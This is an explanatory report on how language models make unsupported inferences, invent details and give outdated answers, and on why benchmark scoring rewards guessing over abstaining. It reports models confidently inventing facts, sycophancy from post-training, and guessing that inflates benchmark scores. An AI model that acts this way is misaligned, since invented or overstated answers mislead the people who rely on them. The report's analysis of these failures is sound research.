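# Unsupported inferences, invented details and outdated answers in language-model question answering and summarisation

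## Three kinds of error and the systems that make them

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to a written request. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people use them to look up facts and shorten long documents. Output is called non-agentic when the system only returns text and takes no action, so any effect passes through the reader. Such output can still do damage. In May 2026 the New York Times amended an article because a remark it attributed to Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservatives, was an AI tool's summary of his views, written as a quotation. The editors' note, reproduced in the software developer Simon Willison's *36 posts tagged “hallucinations”*, faulted the reporter for not checking what the tool had returned.

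A language model can make at least three kinds of error when it answers questions or summarises text. It may present an inference as though the source contained it, invent a plausible detail to fill a gap, or give a fact that changes over time without the date when it was true. All three result from the way the model composes an answer.

### How a model produces an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* (Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev, 2026) puts one token at about three quarters of an English word. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how far the choice may stray from the most likely token, which is one reason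 the same question can get different answers.

Developers build these models in two stages. In pre-training, they adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of existing text. As a by-product, the weights come to encode facts from the text, along with its errors and outdated information. In post-training, developers use example answers and rewards for good responses to turn the model into an assistant. It then follows instructions far better, but it also tends to agree with the user. Sharpton and colleagues describe this side effect, known as sycophancy.

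Neither stage gives the model a way to look a fact up. It produces true and invented sentences by the same calculation and in the same assured tone. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular assistants what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude an investment fund, and DeepSeek "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none abstained, which means declining to answer, wholly or in part, because the information is missing or uncertain. Kalai and colleagues attribute this partly to scoring systems that reward guessing.

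A model's training data also ends at a cutoff date, which always falls before the model's release. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists a cutoff of June 2026 for a model released on 1 September, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 30 April 2026. Anthropic also lists June 2026 for the newer Claude Fable 5.2, so in December 2026 that model's built-in knowledge is about six months old. Developers can fill individual gaps by hand. Willison (2026) published a passage from Claude's standing instructions which says that Anthropic suspended two of its models in June 2026 and then restored them, and that Claude has this information "only from this notice".

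A model may answer from memory, using only its weights. It may answer from retrieval, where software fetches documents at the time of the question and adds them to the model's input. Or the user may supply a text and ask for a summary. Many assistants now search the web by default, so the training cutoff doesn't limit their answers to questions that trigger a search. But Sharpton and colleagues warn that retrieval changes where errors occur and doesn't eliminate them, since a model can misread the page it has found. The page can also be out of date.

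### One reply, three errors

In November, a museum publishes a short notice saying that it closes at 17:00 in winter and that most of its exhibitions are free. The following June, a visitor asks an assistant about closing time, price and parking. The software retrieves the notice, and the model answers, "It closes at 17:00, entry is free and parking costs £5."

Suppose the museum stays open until 18:00 in summer. Then "it closes at 17:00" is an **outdated answer**, one that the model gives as current when it is no longer true. The model could have avoided the error by keeping the notice's phrase "in winter", which is a validity condition, a statement of when or under what circumstances an answer holds. The November date could have served as another, but the reply leaves out both.

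"Entry is free" is an **unsupported inference**, a conclusion that the source or evidence does not establish but that is worded as if it did. The answer changes "most" to "all" and turns a remark about exhibitions into one about admission to the building. The visitor may still have to pay at the door or for the exhibition they came to see.

"Parking costs £5" is an example of **gap filling**, in which a model supplies plausible content when it should have said that it lacked the information. The notice does not mention parking. Five pounds is a plausible charge for a museum car park, and an exact figure gives the impression that somebody has looked it up.

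A good answer based on the same notice might be: "The only notice I found dates from November. It gives a winter closing time of 17:00, so the hours in June may differ. Most exhibitions were free then, but some may charge, and I can't tell whether there is an entrance fee. I found nothing about parking. I suggest checking all three with the museum." This answer is longer and less satisfying, but it abstains on parking and partly on price, and it makes clear that the closing time applies in winter.

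The three kinds of error overlap somewhat. Applying winter hours in June is a kind of inference, and the missing summer timetable could be described as a gap. In practice, we can tell the errors apart by checking what each claim was based on. The closing time was based on a statement that was true in winter, the claim of free entry was based on a weaker statement, and the parking fee had no basis.

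Summaries show the same difference between overstating a source and inventing details. *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026) describes what happened when the researcher Sam Illingworth asked Claude, in April 2026, to summarise a paper he had co-written about poetry workshops and environmental change. Claude wrote that the paper had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The study was qualitative, had nothing to do with memory and contained no such figure, and he noticed only because the paper was his own. By November, in his experience, invented references had almost stopped, but he was finding overclaims, such as a correlation reported as a cause. This is one user's impression, but it supports treating the two errors separately, since a tool can improve on one while the other persists.

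*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) tests 14 models with 3,000 questions on four kinds of gap: things that do not exist, events after the model's cutoff, very obscure facts, and values missing from a document the model has been given. The parking fee belongs to the last kind. The combined score covers how often a model held back or hedged, how often it avoided flat falsehoods, and how well its stated confidence matched its correctness. Scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.81, although almost all the models were near perfect at extracting information that a document did contain. Noticing that information is missing is evidently a separate skill from finding information that is there. The models ran without retrieval or step-by-step reasoning, so the scores do not show how they perform with either.

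### Faithfulness and factual accuracy

An answer is faithful if it agrees with the material the model was given, and factually accurate if it agrees with the world, whatever that material says. Faithfulness and accuracy usually go together, and much confusion comes from answers that have only one of them.

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) distinguished unsupported content from false content in a study of one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. One article about Zac Goldsmith's candidacy for mayor of London did not give the year of the election, but one model's summary included "2016". The year was correct, but adding it was unfaithful to the article. Trained annotators checked summaries of 500 articles and found unsupported content in more than 70% of the summaries. Over 90% of the material added from outside the article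 was wrong. Those systems are now obsolete, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models, but they do show why a true addition is poor evidence that a system's additions are safe.

Researchers disagree about whether a true addition counts as an error. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept background knowledge that improved a summary, provided it was correct. *FaithBench* (2024), a test of summarisation by newer models, applies a stricter rule, under which a summary that calls water odourless fails if the passage says water has a smell. Which rule is right depends on what the reader wants. The correct fact is more useful to someone learning about water, but someone who needs to know what a contract, a witness or a politician said is misinformed if the summary attributes a different statement to them, even a true one. The answer that the museum's car park charges £5 was still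 a guess, even if it happens to be correct.

Conversely, an answer can be faithful to its source but false. If the November notice had given 17:00 without mentioning winter, a model could have copied it word for word and misled visitors in June. An unreliable source has the same effect as an outdated one. In December 2024, a Google search for "encanto 2" brought up an AI summary with a plot, directors and a release date for a nonexistent sequel to the Disney film. Willison followed the link and found that the details came from a wiki of ideas invented by fans.

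When a model answers from memory, its training data takes the place of the document. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with a September 2023 cutoff that names Tokyo, in 2021, as the latest Summer Olympics, when the right answer at the time of writing was Paris, in 2024. The reply matched everything the model had learned, and the paper does not count it as a hallucination because the two errors have different remedies. Abstention stops a model from inventing things but does not give it newer facts, which retrieval can supply.

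### Why "hallucination" blurs these cases

Most of the literature groups all three kinds of error under "hallucination", the usual term for plausible but false or unsupported model output, though its meaning varies between papers. Summarisation research first used it to mean the opposite of faithfulness, and *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) still defines it that way. Later writers extended it to errors about the world. For *AI Hallucinations* (2024), Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta searched fourteen databases for definitions and found no consistent use.

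The number of hallucinations in the museum reply depends on the definition. All three clauses are hallucinations under the *FaithBench* definition, since the notice supports none of them. Only the parking fee qualifies in the older sense that the digital-literacy writer Mike Caulfield defends, in a post that Willison quotes, because the model invented only the fee. Under the *HalluLens* definition, the closing time is a hallucination if the model was given the notice, but not if it had learned an undated "17:00" in training. A "hallucination rate" can therefore count one, two or three errors in the same sentence, so two rates are comparable only if their definitions match.

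Some definitions of hallucination leave out whether the answer sounded confident. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers from five leading conferences and found that only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, but 4 said their own work had done so. The distinction matters a good deal to readers, who are more likely to check an answer like "I'm not sure, perhaps £5" than one like "parking costs £5".

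Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object to "hallucination" because in psychiatry it means a perception without an outside stimulus, and a language model perceives nothing. They prefer "confabulation", the clinical word for false details that a patient produces without intent to deceive and without recognising them as false, though they concede that fewer people know it. "Confabulation" suits gap filling well but the other errors less well. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, exclude cases where a model repeats an error from its training data, and call such a model "simply misinformed". *Confabulation* (2024) adds that "confabulation" is as anthropomorphic as "hallucination" and that many authors use the two interchangeably.

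The replacement term, "confabulation", has no settled technical meaning either. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses it only for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, as when a model names the target of the drug sotorasib correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Kim and colleagues use it only for errors that persist however the question is reworded, and would put the sotorasib case in their other category, "semantic illusion". The two definitions are nearly opposite. Terms that describe the fault directly, such as "outdated answer", are less ambiguous.

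### From a wrong answer to a person affected

How much harm non-agentic output does depends on the reader as much as on the model. A simple product sets out the chain:

**people affected = answers given × share wrong × share of wrong answers accepted × share of those acted on**

In a hypothetical example, an assistant gives a million answers about museums, and 5% of them (50,000) are wrong. Readers accept 60% of the wrong answers (30,000) and act on a tenth of those, so 3,000 people find the museum closed or arrive without enough money. The following sections examine each factor, starting with why wrong answers arise and how common they are, then what people do with them.

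The last two factors involve reliance and verification. Reliance means letting an answer affect one's decision, and over-reliance means doing so when the answer is wrong. Verification means checking an answer against another source, whether or not the check finds the error. A reader who checks the museum's hours on a travel site that copied the same November notice has verified the answer but still has the wrong hours. The third factor also concerns only wrong answers, so it can't be estimated from a survey showing that people trust most of what an assistant tells them. Those people may be better or worse at spotting wrong answers than the general figure suggests.

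Research on the factors is uneven. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews technical research that has become precise about which errors occur and how often, but has largely not measured how users interpret them. In *New sources of inaccuracy?*, Shao (2025) divides the field into supply and demand sides and says the idea that fluent, authoritative-sounding errors are especially persuasive still needs testing.

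Multiplying the factors as if they were independent can also mislead. Wording alone can change acceptance, as when a validity condition prompts the visitor to look up the summer hours. Accuracy may change it too. Illingworth observes that people stop looking for mistakes when mistakes become rarer. If that holds generally, halving the share of wrong answers would reduce the harm by less than half.

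The product also leaves out how badly each person is affected. Kalai and colleagues note that a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift. And the product includes only the first reader, who can pass the error on to many others. A single reporter accepted the sentence about Poilievre and passed it on to the newspaper's readers as fact.

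## Why training and scoring favour a guess over "I don't know"

A model that lacks a fact often guesses instead of abstaining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

The paper is the preprint of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the April 2026 *Nature* article that supplied the PGGB example. Its explanation has two parts. Pre-training leaves a model with some wrong answers even if every sentence in the training text is true. Post-training could teach the model to abstain in those cases, but the tests developers use to compare models give points for lucky guesses and none for "I don't know".

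### Why true training text still leads to errors

Pre-training teaches a model to match the probabilities of the language as a whole, including statements missing from its training text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that does this well will make certain errors, even if all its training text is true. A model could avoid errors by replying "I don't know" to everything or by copying out true sentences it had seen, but it would then match those probabilities poorly.

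The proof compares writing statements with judging them. It uses a test in which half the items are valid statements drawn from ordinary text and half are plausible but wrong statements picked at random. The task, which Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid, is to label each item as valid or wrong.

Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. We label a statement valid if its probability is above a cut-off and wrong if it is not. The cut-off is one divided by the number of wrong statements on the list. This classifier can fail in two ways, and both have consequences for the text that the model writes:

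- **It accepts a wrong statement.** The model must have given that statement a probability above the cut-off, so it will sometimes write it.
- **It rejects a valid statement.** Some ordinary, true text then falls below the cut-off. If the model's output matches ordinary text in this respect, a similar share of its output also falls below the cut-off. Valid statements can account for very little of that share, because there are few of them and each has a tiny probability. Most of it must therefore be wrong.

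Adding the two failures together gives a lower limit on how often the model writes something wrong:

**error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of wrong statements) − δ**

The factor of 2 appears because valid and wrong statements each make up half of the test. The last term, δ (delta), is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the cut-off and the share of ordinary text that does.

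Suppose a model must name the birthday of a person whose birthday never appeared in its training text. It has no reason to favour any date, so it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the cut-off is 1/364. Every date's probability is just below that, so the classifier rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, but that date makes up half the test, so its misclassification rate is 50%. Here δ is zero, and the formula gives an error rate of at least 2 × 50% − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also about 99.7%.

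### Calibration

The limit is only useful if δ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is usually small after pre-training, because pre-training makes a model calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. The proof needs only a weaker condition, which compares the model with ordinary text at a single cut-off.

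Pre-training pushes δ towards zero because it minimises cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the text that actually appeared. Suppose that 60% of ordinary text lies above the cut-off but only 50% of the model's output does. Scaling up all the probabilities above the cut-off a little, and scaling down the rest, would then reduce the loss. Training keeps making such improvements until none are left, at which point δ is close to zero.

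OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this account. The model was well calibrated after pre-training and less so after reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that uses rewards. These results cover only one older model and one type of question, but Kalai and colleagues say other studies have often found that pre-trained models are calibrated too.

A model can avoid the formula's lower limit on errors by always replying "I don't know". It then makes no errors, but it puts all its probability on a sentence that ordinary text seldom contains, so its δ is large and the lower limit falls to zero. For this reason Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. Their example is a database of questions and answers, joined to a calculator and programmed to say "I don't know" to anything else, which would never hallucinate. OpenAI's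 *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, likewise explains that accuracy can't reach 100% because some questions have no answer that anyone could find, but that a model can abstain on those.

Such a database would be much less useful than a language model. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples will either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Abstaining avoids errors but reduces coverage, and much of the disagreement about whether hallucination is "inevitable" stems from different expectations about coverage.

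### Facts that appear once

The general formula doesn't give the size of the misclassification rate, but Kalai and colleagues can estimate it from the training text for what they call arbitrary facts. These are facts that no pattern would help anyone work out. Birthdays are the standard example, since knowing a thousand of them doesn't help you work out another.

The estimate uses the **singleton rate**, the share of training statements whose subject appears exactly once. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, of which 800 are about people like Einstein, whose birthdays appear repeatedly, and 200 are about people whose birthdays appear once, perhaps in an obituary. The singleton rate is 200/1,000, or 20%. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

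Singletons, the facts that appear only once in the training text, indicate how much that text left out, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. A model may memorise the singletons themselves perfectly well. If 20 of the first 100 birds that a birdwatcher records are the only ones of their species so far, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, a singleton rate of 20% for birthdays suggests that about a fifth of birthday statements in the wider language concern people whose birthdays the model never saw. If the model names a date for one of these people, it will nearly always be wrong.

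The "about" covers several correction terms. With N training statements and 364 wrong dates per person, the theorem guarantees the following with a probability of at least 99%:

**error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ**

For a perfectly calibrated model and a singleton rate of 20%, this formula gives a minimum error rate of about 18% when N is 100 million. The minimum falls below 8% when N is one million, and the formula guarantees no minimum when N is 10,000. So the minimum is close to 20% only for very large collections of text. It is also close to the highest minimum that could be proved, because Kalai and colleagues show that a calibrated method can have an error rate of roughly the singleton rate.

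All these percentages depend on how often each person comes up, so a celebrity whose birthday appears in thousands of documents counts for far more than someone with a single obituary. Users will see fewer errors than the singleton rate suggests if they ask mostly about celebrities, and more if they ask mostly about their neighbours.

### Errors that the singleton rate doesn't explain

Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom get frequently mentioned facts wrong. When a model does invent the title or year of a paper that thousands of others cite, the singleton rate can't be the reason, because the correct reference appeared many times in the training data. Part of the explanation may be the internal circuits that affect whether a model answers or abstains, described in the next section.

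Other errors arise because a model is poorly suited to the task. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The model had the information it needed, since the word was in the question, but language models process text as tokens such as "SEE" rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1.

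A trigram model, an older type of language model, predicts each word from the two words before it. It can't tell whether "was completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the "she" or "he" is too far back. If the two sentences are equally common, it will get at least half of them wrong however much text it learns from. A better design would reduce these errors.

The theorem also assumes that all the training text is valid. Real training text contains errors, so real error rates may be higher than the limit. Post-training does reduce some inherited errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

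The theory fits gap filling best. It explains less about summaries that overstate their source, because the necessary information is usually in the document and the model has misused it. It also fits outdated answers poorly. Kalai and colleagues define an error by the question and the reply alone, and they acknowledge that this excludes mistakes that depend on other context, such as when a user asks about phones but means landlines. The date of a question is also part of that context, as in the example of the museum's winter closing time.

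### How right-or-wrong marking rewards guesses

To explain why post-training hasn't removed these errors, Kalai and colleagues point to benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions developers use to compare models.

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right then earns 0.3 points on average, while abstaining earns 0. Any guess that might be right, even one with a 1% chance, therefore scores higher on average than abstaining.

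Scoring can favour guessing even if the model has no information about the marking scheme, because developers can use scores to choose which version to release. Suppose a developer tests two versions of a model on 1,000 questions. Both answer the same 700 correctly. On the other 300, version A abstains and version B guesses, getting 90 right and 210 wrong. B therefore scores 79% to A's 70%. A developer who picks the version with the higher score will release B, even though A gave no wrong answers.

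In 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine used right-or-wrong marking and gave no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades each reply from 1 to 10. Under its marking guide, "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains an invented detail. Several of the other benchmarks also use language models as graders, which sometimes accept a bluff as correct.

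The same marking discourages milder forms of caution. "Sometime in autumn" is a true and fairly useful answer to a question about Kalai's birthday, but it earns no credit if the grader requires an exact date. A fixed answer key also gives no extra credit for saying when an answer applies, so "17:00" and "17:00 in winter" would earn the same point, although the second is much safer for the visitor.

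### Stating the penalty

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Let p be the chance that an answer is right, and let L be the number of points lost for a wrong one. A right answer earns one point and abstaining earns 0. The average score for answering is then:

**p − (1 − p) × L**

Answering is worthwhile when this is above zero, which happens when p is greater than **t = L/(1 + L)**. With a penalty of 1 the threshold is 1/2, so a model should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. With a penalty of 3 the threshold is 3/4. A test designer can also start from the threshold and work out the penalty, using L = t/(1 − t). (The preprint lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

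| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Average score if 30% likely to be right | Average score if 60% likely | Average score if 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | above 50% | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | above 75% | −1.8 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | above 90% | −6.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

In the two-version example, a penalty of 1 would give A 700 points and B 580. A penalty of 3 would reduce B's score to 160.

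Some exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalised wrong answers, and researchers have built similar penalties into specialised hallucination tests. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the instructions, an approach also known as open-rubric scoring, and including it in the mainstream benchmarks that developers already compete on. They argue that a separate hallucination test does little good if a model that does well on it scores worse on nine others.

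Stating the penalty makes the comparison fairer. When penalties are hidden, a cautious model may do well on one test and badly on another with a different penalty, and neither result shows which model is better. With a stated penalty, one model can do well at every penalty level by adjusting how often it abstains. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration: the model answers only when its chance of being right is above the stated threshold, though it doesn't have to give a percentage. Testers can check for this by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the error rates.

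### A test with SimpleQA

The *Nature* version adds a case study using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with one correct answer each. According to *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, the guide to the accompanying code, the experiment puts all 4,326 questions to four leading models under different instructions about when to abstain. The study also tries a simple method of reducing errors by taking two answers from the model and abstaining if they disagree.

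The consistency check lowers a model's score under accuracy scoring but can raise it when wrong answers carry a stated penalty. Suppose the check removes 100 wrong answers and 20 right ones. Under accuracy scoring, the model loses 20 points for the right answers and gains nothing for removing the wrong ones. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, it also gains 100 points, for a net gain of 80. With a penalty of 3, the net gain is 280. In general, the check raises the score whenever L times the number of wrong answers removed is greater than the number of right answers removed, where L is the penalty per wrong answer.

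This is good evidence that accuracy scores can make a safer system look worse, but weaker evidence about why current models guess, because it doesn't measure how much benchmark scores influence the way developers train models. The consistency check also catches only errors that vary between answers. It would have caught the three different birthdays, but a model that has learned an outdated fact from thousands of old web pages may give the same wrong answer both times it is asked.

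### Limits of the remedy

A penalty for wrong answers lowers the expected score from guessing, but it gives a model no information about how likely it is to be right. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time on some type of question but acts as though it were right 90% of the time. It will answer even when the threshold is 75%, and will lose 1.8 points per question on average. Better scoring therefore helps only to the extent that a model can recognise which questions it is likely to get wrong. Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that a model's internal activity carries signals about whether its answer is correct, which training could use. The next section covers those signals and training that rewards abstention.

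Choosing the penalty is also difficult. Ideally it would reflect the harm a wrong answer does, but Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the product and the user. If a wrong closing time does a museum visitor three times as much harm as a right one does good, the assistant should be at least 75% sure before answering. If a wrong drug dose does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, it should be at least 99% sure. No single benchmark score can represent both cases. Kalai and colleagues reply that stating the thresholds matters more than their exact values, and that even arbitrary ones would let testers see whether a model adjusts to them.

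They concede that sorting replies into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" is crude. A biography with one wrong date counts as an error, just like one that is wrong throughout. The scheme also has no natural place for a reply that answers half the question or asks the user what they meant. Many of the best replies to real questions do one of these, like the museum answer that gave the winter hours and abstained on parking.

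Even with retrieval, right-or-wrong marking still favours guessing over admitting that the search found nothing reliable.

Three of the paper's four authors were at OpenAI, and the paper places much of the responsibility on benchmarks shared across the field. That seems partly fair, because a company that releases a more cautious model may well fall in the public rankings. But each developer also designs its own training and internal tests, and could penalise wrong answers there without waiting for anyone else.

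### What developers say they want

Developers' published rules favour honesty about uncertainty. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the Model Spec, the company's public document describing how its models should behave. The new version is built around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that this value covers being truthful about what the model knows and what it is uncertain about.

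Expressing uncertainty had a lower rank in the early 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that "Do not lie" was a user-level principle, while "Express uncertainty" was only a guideline. A user has to override a user-level principle explicitly, but hints in the context can be enough to override a guideline. Guessing a birthday is not quite lying, since the model may not be concealing any better information, so the weaker rule was the more relevant one when a model guessed missing details.

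Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, also asks the model to be calibrated about its confidence. It differs from OpenAI's Model Spec more in approach than in aim. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's as more concerned with character and virtue.

A general commitment to honesty about uncertainty doesn't specify how sure a model should be before it answers. Almost everyone would agree that a model shouldn't invent a birthday when it has no information, but it is much less clear what it should do when it has a 60% chance of being right and the user wants a quick answer. Mowshowitz similarly criticises the new Spec because many of its added examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases. A test designer who states a penalty for wrong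 answers at least has to choose a number.

These documents describe intended behaviour, and actual behaviour falls short of it. The German news site KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In compliance tests that OpenAI published on its alignment research blog, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s per cent overall, and honesty and transparency was among the areas that improved. OpenAI cautions that some improvement was to be expected, because the Spec had changed since it trained the older models. The overall score covers the whole Spec, including how models handle conflicting instructions and sensitive situations, so a score of 87% doesn't mean that a model guesses 13% of the time.

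## How a model comes to invent an answer it does not have

When a model answers without a source document and its weights lack the fact, it can only abstain or invent an answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of". The name was unfamiliar to the model, but it completed the sentence with "pickleball". When the researchers asked the same question as a user talking to an assistant, the model apologised and did not name a sport.

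Pre-training explains the first reply, since the name of a sport nearly always follows words like those. Post-training had added a mechanism that blocked this guess when the model acted as an assistant, and the researchers looked for that mechanism inside the model.

### A refusal that familiar names switch off

Their method breaks a model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that become active in response to something recognisable, such as a mention of sport or the name of a particular athlete. It then traces which features strengthen or weaken others as the model computes the next token.

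In the Batkin conversation, a group of features that the researchers labelled "can't answer" produced the refusal. The conversation format alone activates them, so Claude 3.5 Haiku leans towards refusing any question by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this tendency, and they also seem to be active for any name unless suppressed. When the researchers asked about Michael Jordan, his name activated features for known people and known answers, which suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball".

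To test whether the features caused this behaviour, the researchers altered them while the model was running. Turning up the "known answer" features in the Batkin conversation made the model name a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Turning them down in the Jordan conversation sometimes produced words like "Hypothetical" in place of "Basketball". The researchers expected that turning up the "unknown name" features would make the model refuse the Jordan question, but this was not enough. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, so these features are probably only part of the mechanism.

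An earlier study, *Do I Know This Entity?*, also found internal signals of whether a model recognises an athlete or a film.

### A familiar name with the fact missing

The same mechanism can produce an invented answer. The Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write.

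As with any question, the conversation format activated the "can't answer" features. Karpathy's name then activated some of the same "known" features as Michael Jordan's, although more weakly. Those features inhibited the refusal, even though the model could not correctly name one of his papers. Once it had begun to answer, it had to produce a title, and a famous deep-learning paper was a plausible choice for a deep-learning researcher. When the researchers suppressed the "known" features, the "can't answer" features recovered, and with enough suppression the model refused. It also refused when they asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

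The refusal therefore depends on whether the name is familiar, even though the question is about a particular fact. A familiar name usually comes with familiar facts, because a name that appears often in the training data usually appears with many facts about that person. The risk of an invented answer should be greatest when the name is familiar but the fact is not, as with a minor detail about a famous person. This may also be part of why models invent titles and dates for papers that thousands of others cite, which the singleton rate couldn't explain.

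It is unclear how far this generalises, because the researchers studied one model, now several generations old, on a few hand-picked questions. They acknowledge that their method often fails to explain a behaviour at all. They also leave open whether the "known" features reflect any information about what the model can recall or only a guess based on the name.

### The commit-abstain circuit

A broader study, *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), looked at questions that have no answer. It examined ten openly available models from five families, each with between 3 and 14 billion weights, using 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. One dataset, KUQ, includes questions with no definitive answer. The other two pair each question with a text that may lack the answer, a problem the next section covers.

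Nguyen and colleagues measured each model's inclination just before it wrote its first word. Some tokens typically begin an abstention, such as "Unsure" or "Don't know", and they treated all others as the start of an answer. They then compared the highest score in each group:

**commit-abstain margin = highest score for a token that begins an answer − highest score for a token that begins an abstention**

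A positive margin predicts that the model will answer. This simple measure matched what the model did 97.6% of the time.

The margin was generally lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had some information about which questions they couldn't answer. But it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11% for the 9-billion-weight Qwen 3.5 to 41% for the 4-billion-weight Gemma 3.

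To find where the decision is made, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each attention head, which moves information between tokens, and each MLP sublayer, which processes each token separately. They adjusted the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while also pushing every gate first towards open and then towards closed. Most gates moved in the direction they were pushed. Typically about 5% did not, and these belonged to the components that mattered to the decision.

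Components that promote answering tend to be in the model's earlier layers, and those that promote abstention in its later ones. The inclination to answer grew over the first 80% of the layers whether or not the model eventually abstained. It then fell sharply when the model abstained. When the model wrongly answered, the inclination kept rising for longer, and the later correction was too weak to reverse it.

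Nguyen and colleagues confirmed this by strengthening each group of components up to threefold:

| Components strengthened | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Those promoting abstention | 19.7% | 41.5% |
| Those promoting answers | 41.8% | 21.0% |

Each change reduced one kind of error and increased the other by a similar amount. Strengthening the answer-promoting components much further almost eliminated refusals, but strengthening the abstention-promoting ones never eliminated wrong answers, even at 1,000 times their normal strength.

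Removing the abstention-promoting components made the models answer more often, as expected. Surprisingly, removing the answer-promoting components did too. Those components carried much of the information that separates answerable from unanswerable questions, so they do more than promote answers.

In Anthropic's account, the model refuses by default until familiarity removes the refusal, whereas in this one it is inclined to answer from the start and a later signal fails to correct it. The two studies used different models and different types of question, so both may be right. The second study doesn't cover the Karpathy question, because it has a correct answer, which the model got wrong. In both accounts, though, the model had an internal signal to abstain that was too weak to stop it answering. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which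 write out intermediate steps before answering, similarly register internally that a problem can't be solved but answer anyway.

### Questions with no answer or a false premise

The largest comparison of how models behave on such questions is somewhat dated. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some questions had no known answer, some depended on personal opinion, and others left out essential information. For example, one question gives a dog's prescription in milligrams per kilogram and asks how much to give her, without mentioning her weight.

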